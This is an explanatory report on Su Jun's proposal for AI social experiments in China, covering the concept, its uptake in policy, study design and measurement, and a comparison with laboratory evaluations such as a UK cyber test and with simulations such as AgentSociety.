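# Su Jun's AI social experiments: concept, method and evidence

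## What is an AI social experiment, and why did Su Jun call for them?

An AI social experiment (人工智能社会实验) is a study that measures what changes when an AI application enters a real social setting, such as a clinic, a school or a city office. Su Jun, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has argued since 2019 that China should run many of them. Within three years, Chinese ministries had written the proposal into national plans and named 92 places and institutions to carry it out. Tsinghua founded its Institute for Intelligent Society Governance in 2019, and Su still headed it in October 2026, when *第五届智能社会发展与治理论坛举办 聚焦人工智能社会治理* (Xiao, 2026) reported on the institute's latest forum.

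### A loose definition and three requirements

The fullest early statement is a December 2019 article in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* by Su and Huang Cui, a professor of public administration at Zhejiang University. The education ministry's informatization research base in Beijing reprinted it in *智慧教育资讯* (2022) beside essays by scholars who took up the idea. Su and Huang define a social experiment as research on people and organisations in real situations. It studies social science questions in settings that come close to an ideal experiment and that arise from social or political processes or from technological change.

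Su and Huang's definition does not require random assignment, or even a control group. In an ideal experiment, the researcher decides who receives a treatment, usually at random, and compares them with people who do not. Under Su and Huang's definition, the researcher can instead use a difference that arose without their involvement, such as when one hospital buys a diagnostic system and another across town does not.

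Followers have defined the term to involve more active intervention. Wu Di, an education scholar writing in the same newsletter, describes a method for testing the effect of introducing a political, economic or technological factor into a real setting. In *人工智能社会实验的伦理关切*, Yu and Li (2023) describe something closer to a safety trial, which means partially introducing certain AI technologies into society to test whether they are workable while closely monitoring their effects. Tong Lili, another contributor to the newsletter, concedes that scholars have not agreed on a definition and uses the term broadly. One of Tong's examples is China's switch to home schooling in early 2020, which covered 530,000 schools and 280 million students and so left almost no comparison group.

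Su and Huang want AI social experiments to be long-cycle, wide-domain and multidisciplinary (长周期、宽领域、多学科). They don't define each term, so readers have to infer the meanings from the rest of the article and from their followers' work.

Su and Huang describe continuous observation and data collection but don't specify how many months or years it should last. The effects that interest Su, such as changes in how people think or whom they trust, would barely show in the first weeks. But "long" can mean only a few months. Tong argues that short observation and small samples cannot reveal how learners' thinking changes under AI, yet Tong's own worked example, a test of 100 education apps, ran for three months.

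"Wide-domain" (宽领域) refers most naturally to fields of use: medicine, schooling, city management. Wu Di takes it to mean a wide geographical area. Repeating a school trial in ten provinces shows whether the result holds elsewhere, while running trials in schools, clinics and city offices shows whether AI has effects common to its various uses. Su and Huang say that the group behind the proposal drew on computer science, sociology, psychology and medicine, and they want natural and social science to advance together. The reasoning is that an engineer can measure what a system does but will probably miss how it affects a hospital ward or a classroom.

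### The argument, step by step

Su's case starts from a claim about history. Industrial society is giving way to what Su calls the intelligent society (智能社会). *智能社会研究* (Research on the Intelligent Society), a recent book from Su's institute, defines this as a new form and stage of society in which intelligent technologies are in general use and human and machine intelligence develop side by side. It has five features:

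- Information becomes cheap and overabundant.
- Feedback becomes instant, and quick reward crowds out sustained thought.
- Cognition changes, as machine-made works unsettle copyright and online life breeds its own norms and values.
- Organisations loosen, because platform companies rely on flexible labour and the traditional workplace loses its hold on people.
- The margins stir: online networks let marginal groups mobilise in ways that upset established elites.

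All this rests on the book's expectation that AI will overturn how a society produces and checks knowledge, extends trust and creates authority. Su and Huang had argued more simply in 2019 that earlier machines lacked the human ability to think and decide, that the new ones have it, and that it is an open question whether they will also weigh ethics, feeling and culture when they use it.

Most of this first step is assertion. The 2019 article supports it with warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, and with a line from the British scientist J. D. Bernal about science opening the way both to better lives and to destruction. The book treats as settled the claim that recommendation algorithms make group polarisation markedly worse, though this is the kind of claim an experiment should test.

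Su and Huang argue that governing AI requires an overall grasp of the society AI is producing, and that this grasp must come from practical evidence, above all from social experiments. They do not really show that reasoning from theory would fail. Yu and Li supply the missing premise when they write that AI will create risks that are often hard to foresee or assess. *智能社会研究* adds that the risks keep changing as the technology does, but it is inconsistent about prediction. It faults organisations and professionals for extrapolating in straight lines from old habits of thought, yet two pages earlier it uses Moore's law and similar regularities to project that the intelligent society will develop far faster than agricultural or industrial society did.

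According to the book, legislation alone is not enough because familiar policy tools are becoming less effective. It argues that declarations, consensus statements and initiatives lack binding force, and that the command-and control instruments officials are used to (orders backed by penalties) will fail too. For the second claim, it cites Su's own 2021 textbook on science and technology policy, and it gives no example of an AI rule that failed.

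The case against declarations has some support. Xue Lan, another Tsinghua policy scholar, notes in the newsletter that a German non-profit's database holds more than 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines from five years, and that they differ little. Xue finds this hopeful, as a basis for global agreement. The case against binding rules has much less support, and the Chinese government has acted as if such rules have some use. In January 2022 four agencies issued regulations that forbid recommendation algorithms from luring users into addiction or overspending.

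Su and Huang urged China to act while AI applications were only starting out and before lock-in, the point at which so many people and firms have built around a technology that changing it costs too much. That description was fair in December 2019 but fits poorly now. Su's institute seems to agree, since the book says that generative AI has already thoroughly remade the face of society. Experiments could still guide changes to systems already in use, but those changes will cost more, and researchers will have a harder time finding people whom AI has not reached to form a control group.

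The weakest point is scale. Su and Huang write that by starting small, researchers can identify the shocks AI brings without affecting society on a large scale, but they assume without argument that small-scale findings will hold at a larger scale. This is plausible for some effects. A hospital can find out whether a diagnostic tool makes its doctors careless before every hospital buys one. But the dangers the article lists include mass unemployment, a widening wealth gap and loss of control over the technology, which arise across a whole economy or society. One office may automate its paperwork and keep all its staff, but that would not show what happens when every office does the same. Working in many domains helps a little, because many sites can show a pattern that one cannot, but it still misses the effects that sites have on each other.

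The findings are then supposed to inform policy. Under the 2019 plan, repeated assessments of AI's social effects would improve standards for data governance, algorithmic responsibility and technical design. They would also help the state balance market-led institutions, which favour risk, with institutions guided by the humanities and social sciences, which favour safety. The plan assumes that officials and companies will act on unwelcome results. China's internet and market regulators issued standardisation guidelines for the field in 2025, so there is at least a channel from research to standards.

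### Dewey, Hawthorne and two senses of "experiment"

Su's texts name two sources for AI social experiments, one of which is the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. He held that people test ideas, including political ones, by acting on them and looking at the consequences. *智能社会研究* traces social experiments to the pragmatism of Dewey and others, and says such experiments let researchers draw robust causal inferences and learn from real situations.

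The other is the Hawthorne studies. From 1924 into the early 1930s, researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works near Chicago varied the lighting, rest breaks and pay of groups of factory workers and recorded their output. Textbooks cite the studies for the finding that workers produced more simply because someone was paying attention to them. Su and Huang present Hawthorne as a large-scale social experiment on how industrial civilisation had changed human psychology and behaviour, and they want similar experiments on AI's effects. The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the original lighting data and, in a reanalysis published in 2011, found the textbook pattern largely missing, with only faint hints that workers responded to being observed.

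Hawthorne is an awkward precedent. It was a long study in a real workplace, as Su wants, but the popular account of it claims more than the data support. If people do change their behaviour under observation, a study of a school with a new AI tutor cannot separate the tutor's effect from the effect of being observed unless researchers observe a school without the tutor just as closely. Su and Huang's definition does not require this comparison.

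Dewey's influence is clearest in what the book calls experimentalist governance (实验主义治理). In this model, people everywhere, from large cities to remote villages, explore the boundary between human and machine intelligence by repeatedly acting, summing up and adjusting. Rules for the intelligent society grow out of that practice, and the book calls this approach the only feasible way to meet the uncertainty ahead.

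Here "experiment" means acting, reviewing the results and adjusting, whereas earlier it meant a controlled study, which fixes a question in advance and isolates a cause. A city that acts and adjusts in this way may improve for years without learning which adjustment mattered. The two methods can work together, with studies supplying evidence for the reviews, but a finding in favour of one does not support the other. The description "only feasible" also depends on the earlier claim that conventional rules are failing. Xu, in *实验主义治理*, uses the same term for a more cautious arrangement, in which government coordinates, companies lead, researchers support and the public takes part, within set procedures for managing risk, protecting rights and granting exemptions from liability.

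### From a research method to a theory of governing

In spring 2019 Su and nine other scholars issued an appeal to carry out AI social experiments and explore a Chinese path to governing the intelligent society. The *Guangming Daily* article followed in December. It was largely scholarly and sought more study of AI's social effects to serve a society with "humanistic warmth" (人文温度). In 2020 Su, Wei Yuming and Huang published 社会实验:人工智能社会影响研究的新路径, which presents social experiments as a new path for research on AI's social impact. In December 2021 Su reused the wording of the 2019 appeal as the title of a two-page journal article.

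Su's *Evidence-Based Research on Intelligent Society Governance by Social Experiments* (2022), published in the first issue of a journal also called 智能社会研究, links the experiments to evidence-based governance. The later book cites it when setting out the aims of such research, which are to track how firms and public bodies reorganise around large models and autonomous systems, follow how opinions polarise and behaviour shifts, and find policy tools that balance the gains against the risks. Su and Huang published the book 社会实验理论与方法评介 (a review of the theory and methods of social experiments) in 2023.

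Su and Wei (2025) make larger claims in *迈向智能社会* (Towards an Intelligent Society). According to its abstract, AI may become an independent actor and bring dangers that range from clashing values to surging energy use, and society needs to discipline the technology. The paper presents AI social experiments as the leading example of a new paradigm, experimentalist governance. It also calls for a shift from governing society with intelligent tools to governing an intelligent society. *Key Ideas and Practical Approaches of Intelligent Social Governance* makes the same distinction and places smart cities and "city brains", the data systems that help run a city, under the older approach of governing with intelligent tools. Su also co-wrote *Large-scale Social Simulator* with Piao, Gao and colleagues (2025), a paper on computer simulation of whole societies.

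The book *智能社会研究* must date from 2025 or 2026, since it counts four consecutive years of events on the theme, starting in 2022, at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy. It describes the 2019 appeal as the first formal statement of the concept of an intelligent society, but this is true only for the book's particular sense of the term. Meng and Wu (2023) credit the first official use to the State Council's AI plan of July 2017. The book acknowledges that plan and the Japanese government's "super-smart society" of 2016 in a footnote, but sets such earlier uses aside because most of them meant governing society with intelligent tools.

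Su has kept adding to the agenda. At the October 2026 forum, Xiao reports, Su listed ten problems for the field, including filter bubbles, internet addiction, energy demand, platform power and machine minds. The institute is also running a social experiment on AI agents that serve people. The chair of Runze, a computing company that shares a research institute with Tsinghua, promised to continue that work jointly.

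### Into government plans

Officials took up the idea within months. In August 2019 the science ministry issued guidance for its AI pilot zones, the cities and districts where it tries out AI technology and policy, and made social experiments one of their tasks. The guidance, which the ministry revised in September 2020, calls for long-cycle, cross-disciplinary empirical research into AI's combined effects on individuals, organisations and society. This wording is close to Su's but omits "wide-domain". Local governments also took up the idea. In its *苏州市建设国家新一代人工智能创新发展试验区实施方案* (2021), the Suzhou city government promised that by 2023 the city's zone would be, among other things, a model area for social experiments centred on "humanistic care".

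In September 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, together with the education ministry and other departments, named the experimental bases (国家智能社会治理实验基地), 10 of them comprehensive and 82 specialised. The national informatization plan of December 2021 then set out a programme of experiments in medicine, city management, care for the elderly, environmental governance, education and risk prevention, plus a research platform to simulate society. Some of the plan's questions are recognisably Su's, such as how AI affects patients and the people who treat them, or whether its use is associated with greater happiness in old age. Others read more like product trials, such as whether AI makes a city's administration more efficient or gives earlier warning of disasters.

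How much of this Su caused is hard to establish. Wang Qinmin, a former vice-chair of China's national political advisory body, told the 2026 forum that the idea had grown from an academic appeal into a national programme. Su and Huang had already given much the same account in 2019. Both accounts come from supporters of the project, but the order of events and the shared vocabulary back them up.

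Adoption also meant that governments with a stake in AI doing well now host the experiments. The science ministry's guidance makes the deep integration of AI with the economy and society the main purpose of the pilot zones, whereas Su and Huang had asked for experiments to find out where AI does harm.

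## How is an experiment designed, and how are AI's social effects measured?

Chinese regulators set out a procedure for AI social experiments in *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）* (2025), standardisation guidelines dated April 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the State Administration for Market Regulation released them on 10 June 2025, according to *China Guidelines for Building Smart Society and Governance Framework*, a summary by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European bodies. The guidelines are a voluntary reference for local governments, research institutes and companies.

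The regulators name no drafters, and the text mentions neither Su nor Tsinghua. Its vocabulary is close to Su's, and at least one scholar at Tsinghua's School of Public Management was working on the subject (Ru, 2025, *Standardization of intelligent social governance*). A Tsinghua contribution is plausible, but without better evidence the credit for the procedure belongs to the regulators.

### The three stages

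In the first stage, preparation, the partners in an experiment pick a pressing problem, then a technology and an application scenario (应用场景) typical of it. They can use an existing setting, such as a hospital that already runs diagnostic software, or build a new one. If they build one, the regulators want them to assess the need first and avoid duplication. This saves money but discourages replication, since showing that a result holds in ten towns means building a similar setting in each.

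Each experiment needs one organization to use the AI, one to study it and one to supply it. For an AI tutor, these might be a city's schools, a university and a software company. The schools must be able to provide the setting, the university must have research capacity and experience of making policy in the field, and the company must have the skill to build the system. The three design the plan together, and it has to cover sites, money, data and ethical risks.

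This division of work should keep a company from evaluating its own product, but the regulators do not require the researchers to be independent of the company or the schools. Tong wants an independent third party to organise experiments in education, but also expects technology companies to supply the underlying data and the measurement algorithms. If a tutoring company's software determines what counts as progress, an independent organiser can't do much about it. Dividing the work can also make it unclear who is responsible for harm. Yu and Li (2024), in *智能社会实验*, argue that such "responsibility gaps" arise within particular scenarios and that people have to resolve them there.

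In the measurement stage, researchers choose what to measure, turn it into variables, draw a sample, and set up an experimental group and a control group. They then collect data through observation, questionnaires, digital records and computation. The control group makes this design stricter than Su and Huang's 2019 definition. But the regulators don't mention random assignment or set a minimum number of sites. They also don't set a minimum duration, although long observation is one of Su's three requirements.

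Feedback and overall evaluation come last. The partners weigh the results alongside how the technology may develop, how far people accept it, and the economic and cultural setting, then produce technical standards, specifications and policy proposals. They also review how well they built the scenario, managed risks, kept to the work plan and used the results. A team could do well in this review even if its causal design were weak. The regulators plan separate standards for judging the accuracy of measurement, but the partners don't have to register their hypotheses in advance or publish a disappointing result.

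### From a vague effect to a variable

Researchers cannot directly measure a change in how an organisation runs, so in the 2025 guidelines' example they record whether it restructures its departments. Likewise, they study changes in people's patterns of movement by looking at the means of transport people use. The guidelines suggest indicators at three levels.

| Level | Typical settings | Effects of interest | Suggested indicators |
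|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals (micro) | Self-driving cars, smart homes, automated customer service | State of mind, behaviour, values, relationships | Frequency of app use, interests, movements; survey answers on risk, acceptance, happiness and security |
| Organisations and industries (meso) | Education, medicine, finance | Workflows, relations within organisations, division of duties | Sales, production efficiency, quality control; changes of strategy, speed of response, coordination across an industry |
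| Society (macro) | Digital government, smart cities, digital villages, emergency management | Public governance, services, emergency response, public participation | Speed of government response, regional growth, energy savings; evenness of public services and satisfaction with them |

The choice of indicator affects what an experiment can show. For example, researchers might want to know whether residents feel safer after their housing estate installs face recognition at its gates, which is one of the questions in the guidelines. They could ask residents to rate how safe they feel walking home at night, before the installation and six months later. They could also count how often residents use the gates. The count is cheaper and more precise, but it is little evidence of how safe residents feel if they have no other way in.

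At the organisational and social levels, the indicators mostly measure performance. The regulators list online platforms' influence on public opinion as an effect to study, but the matching indicators mostly concern efficient government, growth and good services. For organisations, the regulators suggest measuring sales and productivity, but not whether staff lose their jobs or their say over how they work. Structural unemployment appears only later, among the subjects for future standards. A team that followed the list could find that AI had sped up a city office without noticing that it had made the clerks' work worse.

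In *智能社会研究*, Su and co-authors use the same levels to describe risks to individuals (micro), organisations (meso) and society (macro). They also divide benefits and risks by subject: social order, the economy, the environment, human safety, property and privacy, life and health, and organisational change. The guidelines' macro indicators do not cover several of these subjects, including privacy.

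Su, Wei and Huang have also proposed an integrated framework for analysing AI's social impact through the "ecology" of its scenarios (基于场景生态的人工智能社会影响整合分析框架). As the title indicates, it starts from the setting in which people use the AI. The guidelines start from the level at which AI has its effects, and classify education under organisations and industries. But one AI tutor may have effects at several levels, changing how a child studies, what a teacher does and how far rural pupils lag behind urban ones. In their procedure, the regulators partly address this by asking researchers to choose measures that capture the combined effects on individuals, organisations and governance.

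A clearly defined variable can still fail to measure what a study is meant to find out. Tong's trial of 100 education apps was supposed to test whether they lightened pupils' workload and made learning more efficient. A primary school in Guangzhou and a secondary school in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, hosted user tests, while software testers ran automated checks. The team scored the apps on 18 items covering their logic, performance under load and interface. Those scores can show whether an app is well made, but to find out whether children finish their homework sooner, the team would have needed to record homework time with and without the apps.

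### Separating the AI's effect from everything else

The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and what would have happened to the same people without it. Liu, Guo and Shi (2021), in *如何科学评估公共政策？*, base their account of policy evaluation on this counterfactual comparison. A pupil cannot spend the same year both with and without an AI tutor, so researchers need other pupils to estimate the outcome they can't observe.

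Random assignment is the most reliable way to find them. If a draw decides which schools get the tutor, the two groups will differ only by chance, even in things researchers don't measure, such as a head teacher's energy. Wang (2018) points out in *公共管理与政策研究中的实地实验* that researchers then depend less on choosing the right statistical model and control variables. In the textbook chapter *田野实验*, Wu and Dai use the term "field experiment" only for randomised trials in highly realistic conditions.

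Writers on social experiments sometimes use "random" more loosely. Tong credits Sugata Mitra's 1999 "hole in the wall" experiment with following the principle of randomness fairly well. Mitra put a computer in a wall in Kalkaji, India, and watched children teach themselves to use it. By Tong's account, nobody randomly selected which children got access, so Mitra could observe that the children learned but could not measure how much more they learned than children without access.

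Randomisation alone isn't enough for an unbiased estimate of an average effect. Green's *Social Science Experiments* gives three core assumptions. In the usual formulation, the first is random assignment. The second is that assignment changes only the treatment, so a school assigned the tutor must not also get extra teachers as a result. The third is that one participant's treatment does not affect another participant's results.

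In a natural experiment, something other than the researchers assigns subjects to groups in a way that is close to random. Dunning's *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences* covers several types, including regression discontinuity designs, which use a cut-off. If a city gave AI tutors only to schools with average scores below 55, researchers could compare schools just under the line with schools just over it. Comparing a hospital that bought a diagnostic system with one that didn't is not necessarily a natural experiment, because the hospital that bought it may be richer or have more ambitious doctors. Su and Huang's loose definition makes this easy to overlook.

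When researchers have nothing close to random assignment, they can try matching. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers calculate how similar the treated and untreated cases are, then pair the closest. Matching adjusts for recorded differences, such as size or past scores, but not for unrecorded ones, such as the doctors' ambition.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a city gives some of its schools an AI tutor and records average mathematics scores before and after one year.

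| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with the tutor | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Schools without it | 61 | 65 | +4 |

Someone who looked only at the schools with the tutor would credit it with 8 points. Someone who compared the two groups at the end of the year would say 3. A before-and-after comparison with a control group, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

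(68 − 60) − (65 − 61) = 4 points

This removes both the initial gap and the effect of anything that raised scores everywhere, such as an easier exam. One example in the guidelines compares sales before and after a company adopts recommendation software. Without a control group, this is the same kind of before-and-after comparison that gave 8 points.

The 4-point estimate assumes that, without the tutor, scores in the tutor schools would also have risen by 4 points. This assumption, called parallel trends, allows the groups to start at different levels, but without the tutor their scores must change by the same amount. If the tutor schools would have gained 6 points anyway, because they had also hired better teachers, the tutor added only 2. Researchers can check whether the two groups' scores changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more credible, but this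 doesn't prove that it held in the year of the trial.

How precise is the estimate? Suppose the trial covers 2,000 pupils in 40 schools, with 50 pupils from each. Pupils at the same school share teachers, neighbourhoods and timetables, so their results resemble each other and each extra pupil adds less new information. Statisticians measure the resemblance as a correlation. With a within-school correlation of 0.1, the "design effect", the factor by which the variance of an average grows, is:

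1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9

Dividing 2,000 by 5.9 gives the equivalent of about 339 independent pupils. Margins of error grow by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of 5.9. If 20 schools had the tutor and pupils' gains had a standard deviation of 15 points, treating all 2,000 pupils as independent would put the effect between about 2.7 and 5.3 points with 95% confidence. The corrected range is about 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the tutor might have almost no effect.

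Testing 100 pupils in each of the same 40 schools would raise the effective sample size only to about 367. Doubling the schools to 80, with 50 pupils each, would raise it to about 678. The problem is worst for systems that serve a whole city. Surveying 100,000 residents of one city with an AI traffic system describes that city precisely but still provides only one case, and the ten comprehensive experimental bases would provide at most ten cases.

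### What can go wrong

The treatment rarely leaves control groups unaffected. Teachers without the tutor may copy its exercises after talking to teachers who have it. If copying raised the control schools' scores by 1 point, the tutor's true effect in the example would be 5 points, and the estimate of 4 would be too low. Researchers can limit these spillovers by assigning the tutor by district instead of by school, but this leaves fewer independent units and so widens the margin of error. They can also give the tutor to a different share of schools in each district and check whether untreated schools do better where more of their neighbours have it.

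Officials chose the experimental bases, and the guidelines require the body using the AI to be capable already of building the scenario, so these places probably have better equipment, keener managers and more money than most. Drawing lots to decide which willing schools get the AI tutor first, and giving it to the rest a year later, would still yield a fair estimate of its effect in schools like these, but not in a poor county school whose head never wanted it. Su's call for work across many fields and places would help with this only if the places included reluctant and badly equipped ones.

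People also drop out, especially from long studies. In the invented example, suppose a tenth of the pupils in the tutor schools leave before the final test, and that they would have averaged 50. The average of 68 then covers only those who stayed. Including everyone would lower it to 66.2 and reduce the estimated effect from 4 points to 2.2. Researchers usually address this by following everyone, including those who stop using the AI, and counting them in the group the draw assigned them to. A pupil who gives up on the tutor can still take the test, if the pupil and parents agree.

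Effects on a whole society are harder still to measure, because there may be no unaffected group for comparison. If AI changes what everyone reads or how an entire labour market sets wages, it affects every Chinese city. Researchers can compare places that adopted AI early with places that adopted it late, or heavy users with light ones, but these comparisons show only the effects of differences in exposure. Competition can make even these comparisons misleading. If a delivery company with AI dispatch takes 10 customers from a rival without it, difference-in-differences gives an effect of 20 customers, the difference between a gain of 10 and a loss of 10, even though the total number of customers has not changed.

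Su's main solution at this scale is computer simulation, and the regulators also plan standards for "computational experiments". A simulation can include an untouched society for comparison, but its results depend on the behaviour its designers build in.

AI changes quickly, which makes long studies harder to interpret. A company may replace the model behind an AI tutor several times in two years, so a single estimate for the whole period averages over several products. Researchers could freeze the software to keep the comparison consistent, but the results might then describe a system that nobody uses any more. They could instead allow updates and log each version, which keeps the study relevant but makes it hard to separate each version's effects. Pupils in the control schools may also start using chatbots at home. The study would then measure what a school tutor adds for children who already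 have AI, which is useful to know but doesn't answer the original question.

Su's main answer to this is speed. Su and Wei propose experimentalist governance in response to the accelerating maturity of general AI. In *智能社会研究*, Su and co-authors add real-time risk monitoring that combines physical sensors with data on social behaviour. This could help a city that has to decide this year, but faster monitoring does not separate the effect of an update from everything else that happened in the same month.

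Researchers could combine the two approaches by drawing lots to decide which schools receive each update first. The remaining schools would serve as the control group until they received it too. Each comparison would last weeks or months, long enough to detect a change in test scores but probably too short to detect the slow changes in thinking and trust that led Su to ask for long studies.

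## How does this differ from laboratory tests and simulations, and what has it found?

Developers and governments mostly judge AI by laboratory evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks outside the setting where people will use it. Su and Huang's 2019 article does not discuss such tests. The Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base's *Smart Education Newsletter* (2022) reprinted the article. In it, Tong names social, laboratory, computational and thought experiments as the four main kinds of experiment, but does not apply the distinction to tests of AI models. This report's comparison of field studies with model tests therefore goes further than either text, but it helps show which questions need fieldwork.

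### What a laboratory test can settle

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a recent example. The institute built a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks, and tested whether three OpenAI models could break in without human help. It had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

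A field experiment on this question would be unacceptable because it would mean letting a model loose on a real company. The laboratory also makes comparison easy because researchers don't need to find a matching group of untreated companies. All three models faced the same network, so the newer models' success most likely reflects greater ability.

Developers can run such tests before they release a model. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can reach the "Critical" cyber level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was at that level, so it tested its safeguards more heavily.

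The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results do not describe the versions the public can use. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That advice is sensible, since a dangerous ability matters even if nobody knows how often attackers will use it. But the test cannot predict how many companies attackers will break into.

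In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), Britain's science department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise warn that, when AI is used for defence, a high benchmark score may not translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. The government therefore ran weekly hackathons in which specialists used frontier models to scan its public code. This is a step towards Su's approach, because real teams were working on real systems.

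Even a thorough laboratory evaluation of a model cannot detect effects that appear only after people have used the system for a while. For example, a nurse may stop double-checking a diagnostic tool that is usually right. A city office may stop hiring junior clerks, and residents may trust its decisions less once they know that software drafts them.

Simulation is a third way of studying such questions. Researchers build artificial people and change something in their world.

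| | Laboratory evaluation | AI social experiment | Social simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers test | What a model can do, or how it behaves | How people, organisations and society change when they use AI | How artificial people react to a policy or event |
| Setting | Set tasks, often on an isolated computer system | A clinic, school or city office | A computer model of a city or society |
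| Usual length | Hours to weeks | Months to years | Any simulated period, limited by computing costs |
| Comparison | Other models, or human experts | Similar people without the AI | The same simulation without the change |
| Decision it can inform | Whether to release a model, and with what safeguards | Whether to adopt an application, and under what rules | Which policies deserve a real trial |

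### Field trials outside Su's programme

Researchers elsewhere also run field experiments on AI, but without using Su's vocabulary. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an American group that evaluates AI, recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

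The trial used tools from early 2025, and coding models have improved so much since then that the 19% is no guide to current ones. The gap between what programmers believed and what the trial measured is the more durable finding, because it shows how wrong users' own reports can be. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, so the trial could measure how long a task took but not whether months of using AI changed a programmer's skills, which matters for Su's questions.

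An older American trial is better evidence for the value of long observation. In a study published in 2014, which the newsletter summarises, John Pane and colleagues recruited 74 middle schools and 73 high schools in seven states. They paired similar schools and randomly chose one in each pair to adopt an algebra course built around Cognitive Tutor, software that adapts to each pupil and requires pupils to master a topic before moving on. The other school kept its usual course.

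The software had no effect on test scores in the first year. In the second, it raised high school scores enough to move an average pupil up about eight percentile points, an improvement that a one-year trial would have missed. The result for middle schools was not statistically significant. The newsletter's reviewer considered even two years too short and wanted researchers to follow the software's wider social effects, which is close to what Su asks for.

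### AgentSociety, an artificial city

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious simulation connected with the programme. Su is one of the paper's corresponding authors. The software fills an artificial city with "agents", simulated people whose decisions come largely from a large language model. The journal *iFuture* published the paper online in July 2026.

Each agent has a fixed profile, including age, education and personality, and a changing record of its finances, relationships and mood. The software rates six emotions, such as fear and joy, and the agent's support for particular policies, each from 0 to 10. It also ranks the agent's needs, from food and rest up to company and personal growth. The most pressing need prompts a plan, which the software breaks into actions. An agent that needs company might decide to meet a friend, choose a time and go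 to a café. The software then stores what happened and how the agent reacted, and these memories influence the agent's next decision.

The language model does not decide everything. After an agent settles on a type of place and a distance it is willing to travel, a standard formula known as a gravity model picks the destination. The probability of choosing place *j* is:

P(j) = (S(j) / D(j)^β) ÷ the sum of S / D^β over all candidate places

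S is a place's attractiveness, D is its distance and β measures how strongly distance puts people off. Suppose two equally attractive cafés are 1 km and 2 km away, and β is 2. Their weights are 1 and 0.25, so the probability that the agent goes to the nearer one is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. When agents move around the city much as people do, it is therefore partly because of this formula, which researchers developed to describe human travel.

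Piao and colleagues report simulating more than 10,000 agents and 5 million interactions. Each agent has about 492 interactions in a typical day, according to their breakdown, so 5 million interactions cover roughly one simulated day for 10,000 agents. About 466 of the 492 are requests for data about the city, and only nine are messages to other agents. The social experiments for which they report a population used far fewer than 10,000 agents.

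| Experiment | Set-up | Simulated result | Check against human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on gun control | Agents discuss freely, or receive only messages they agree with, or only opposing ones | 39% became more polarised in free discussion and 52% with agreeable messages; 89% became more moderate with opposing ones | No matched data |
| Inflammatory messages | Hundreds of agents react to a real Chinese scandal; the platform suspends accounts or cuts links between users | Inflammatory messages spread further than neutral ones; suspending accounts worked better than cutting links | General agreement with earlier research |
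| Universal basic income | Each agent receives $1,000 a month | Spending rose and depression scores fell | Same direction as a cash trial in Texas |
| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | 1,000 agents in Columbia, South Carolina, receive weather updates | The share of people travelling fell from 70–90% to about 30%, then recovered | Nine days of real travel data |
| Low-carbon travel in Beijing | Six research teams try to persuade 200 agents over one simulated day | All six teams reduced travel emissions the next day | No matched data |

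The Hurricane Dorian experiment had the most demanding check. Simulated trips fell around 30 August and recovered in early September, as real trips did, but the size and speed of the response differed at the storm's peak. Piao and colleagues compare the two curves but give no measure of error. The test was also small, covering nine days in one city, and the language model's training data may have included information about Dorian.

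The basic income result matches the human trial only in direction. It is not hard to predict that people with an extra $1,000 a month will spend more and feel better, but it is harder to predict how long the improvement will last. Sarah Miller and colleagues, who analysed health in the same American trial, reported in 2024 that the payments no longer improved mental health after the first year. A simulation that correctly predicted the improvement but not that it would fade could lead a government to expect a lasting benefit.

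The gun control result, in which opposing messages made 89% of the audience more moderate, looks doubtful beside evidence from humans. In a field experiment published in 2018, the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that shared messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats showed no clear change. The two experiments differ in topic and in the kind of message, so they do not contradict each other outright. The agents may be unusually easy to persuade because developers train chat models to be agreeable.

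In the Beijing experiment, the teams that most strengthened agents' environmental attitudes also cut emissions the most. Piao and colleagues take this as evidence that changing norms changes behaviour. But they had only six teams to compare, and two of the ten questions in their attitude survey are about how the agent would travel, so the survey and the travel record partly measure the same thing.

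None of the five experiments is about the effects of AI. Piao and colleagues mention unemployment at different rates of AI adoption as a subject for later work. To simulate it credibly, they would need observations of how real employers and workers respond when AI is introduced.

Piao and colleagues write in their abstract that simulation "replaces costly and logistically challenging traditional experiments". In the section on inflammatory messages, they make the more modest claim that simulation complements studies of real networks. They also point out, correctly, that human subjects are hard to select, observe closely and follow for years, while researchers can do all of this freely with agents.

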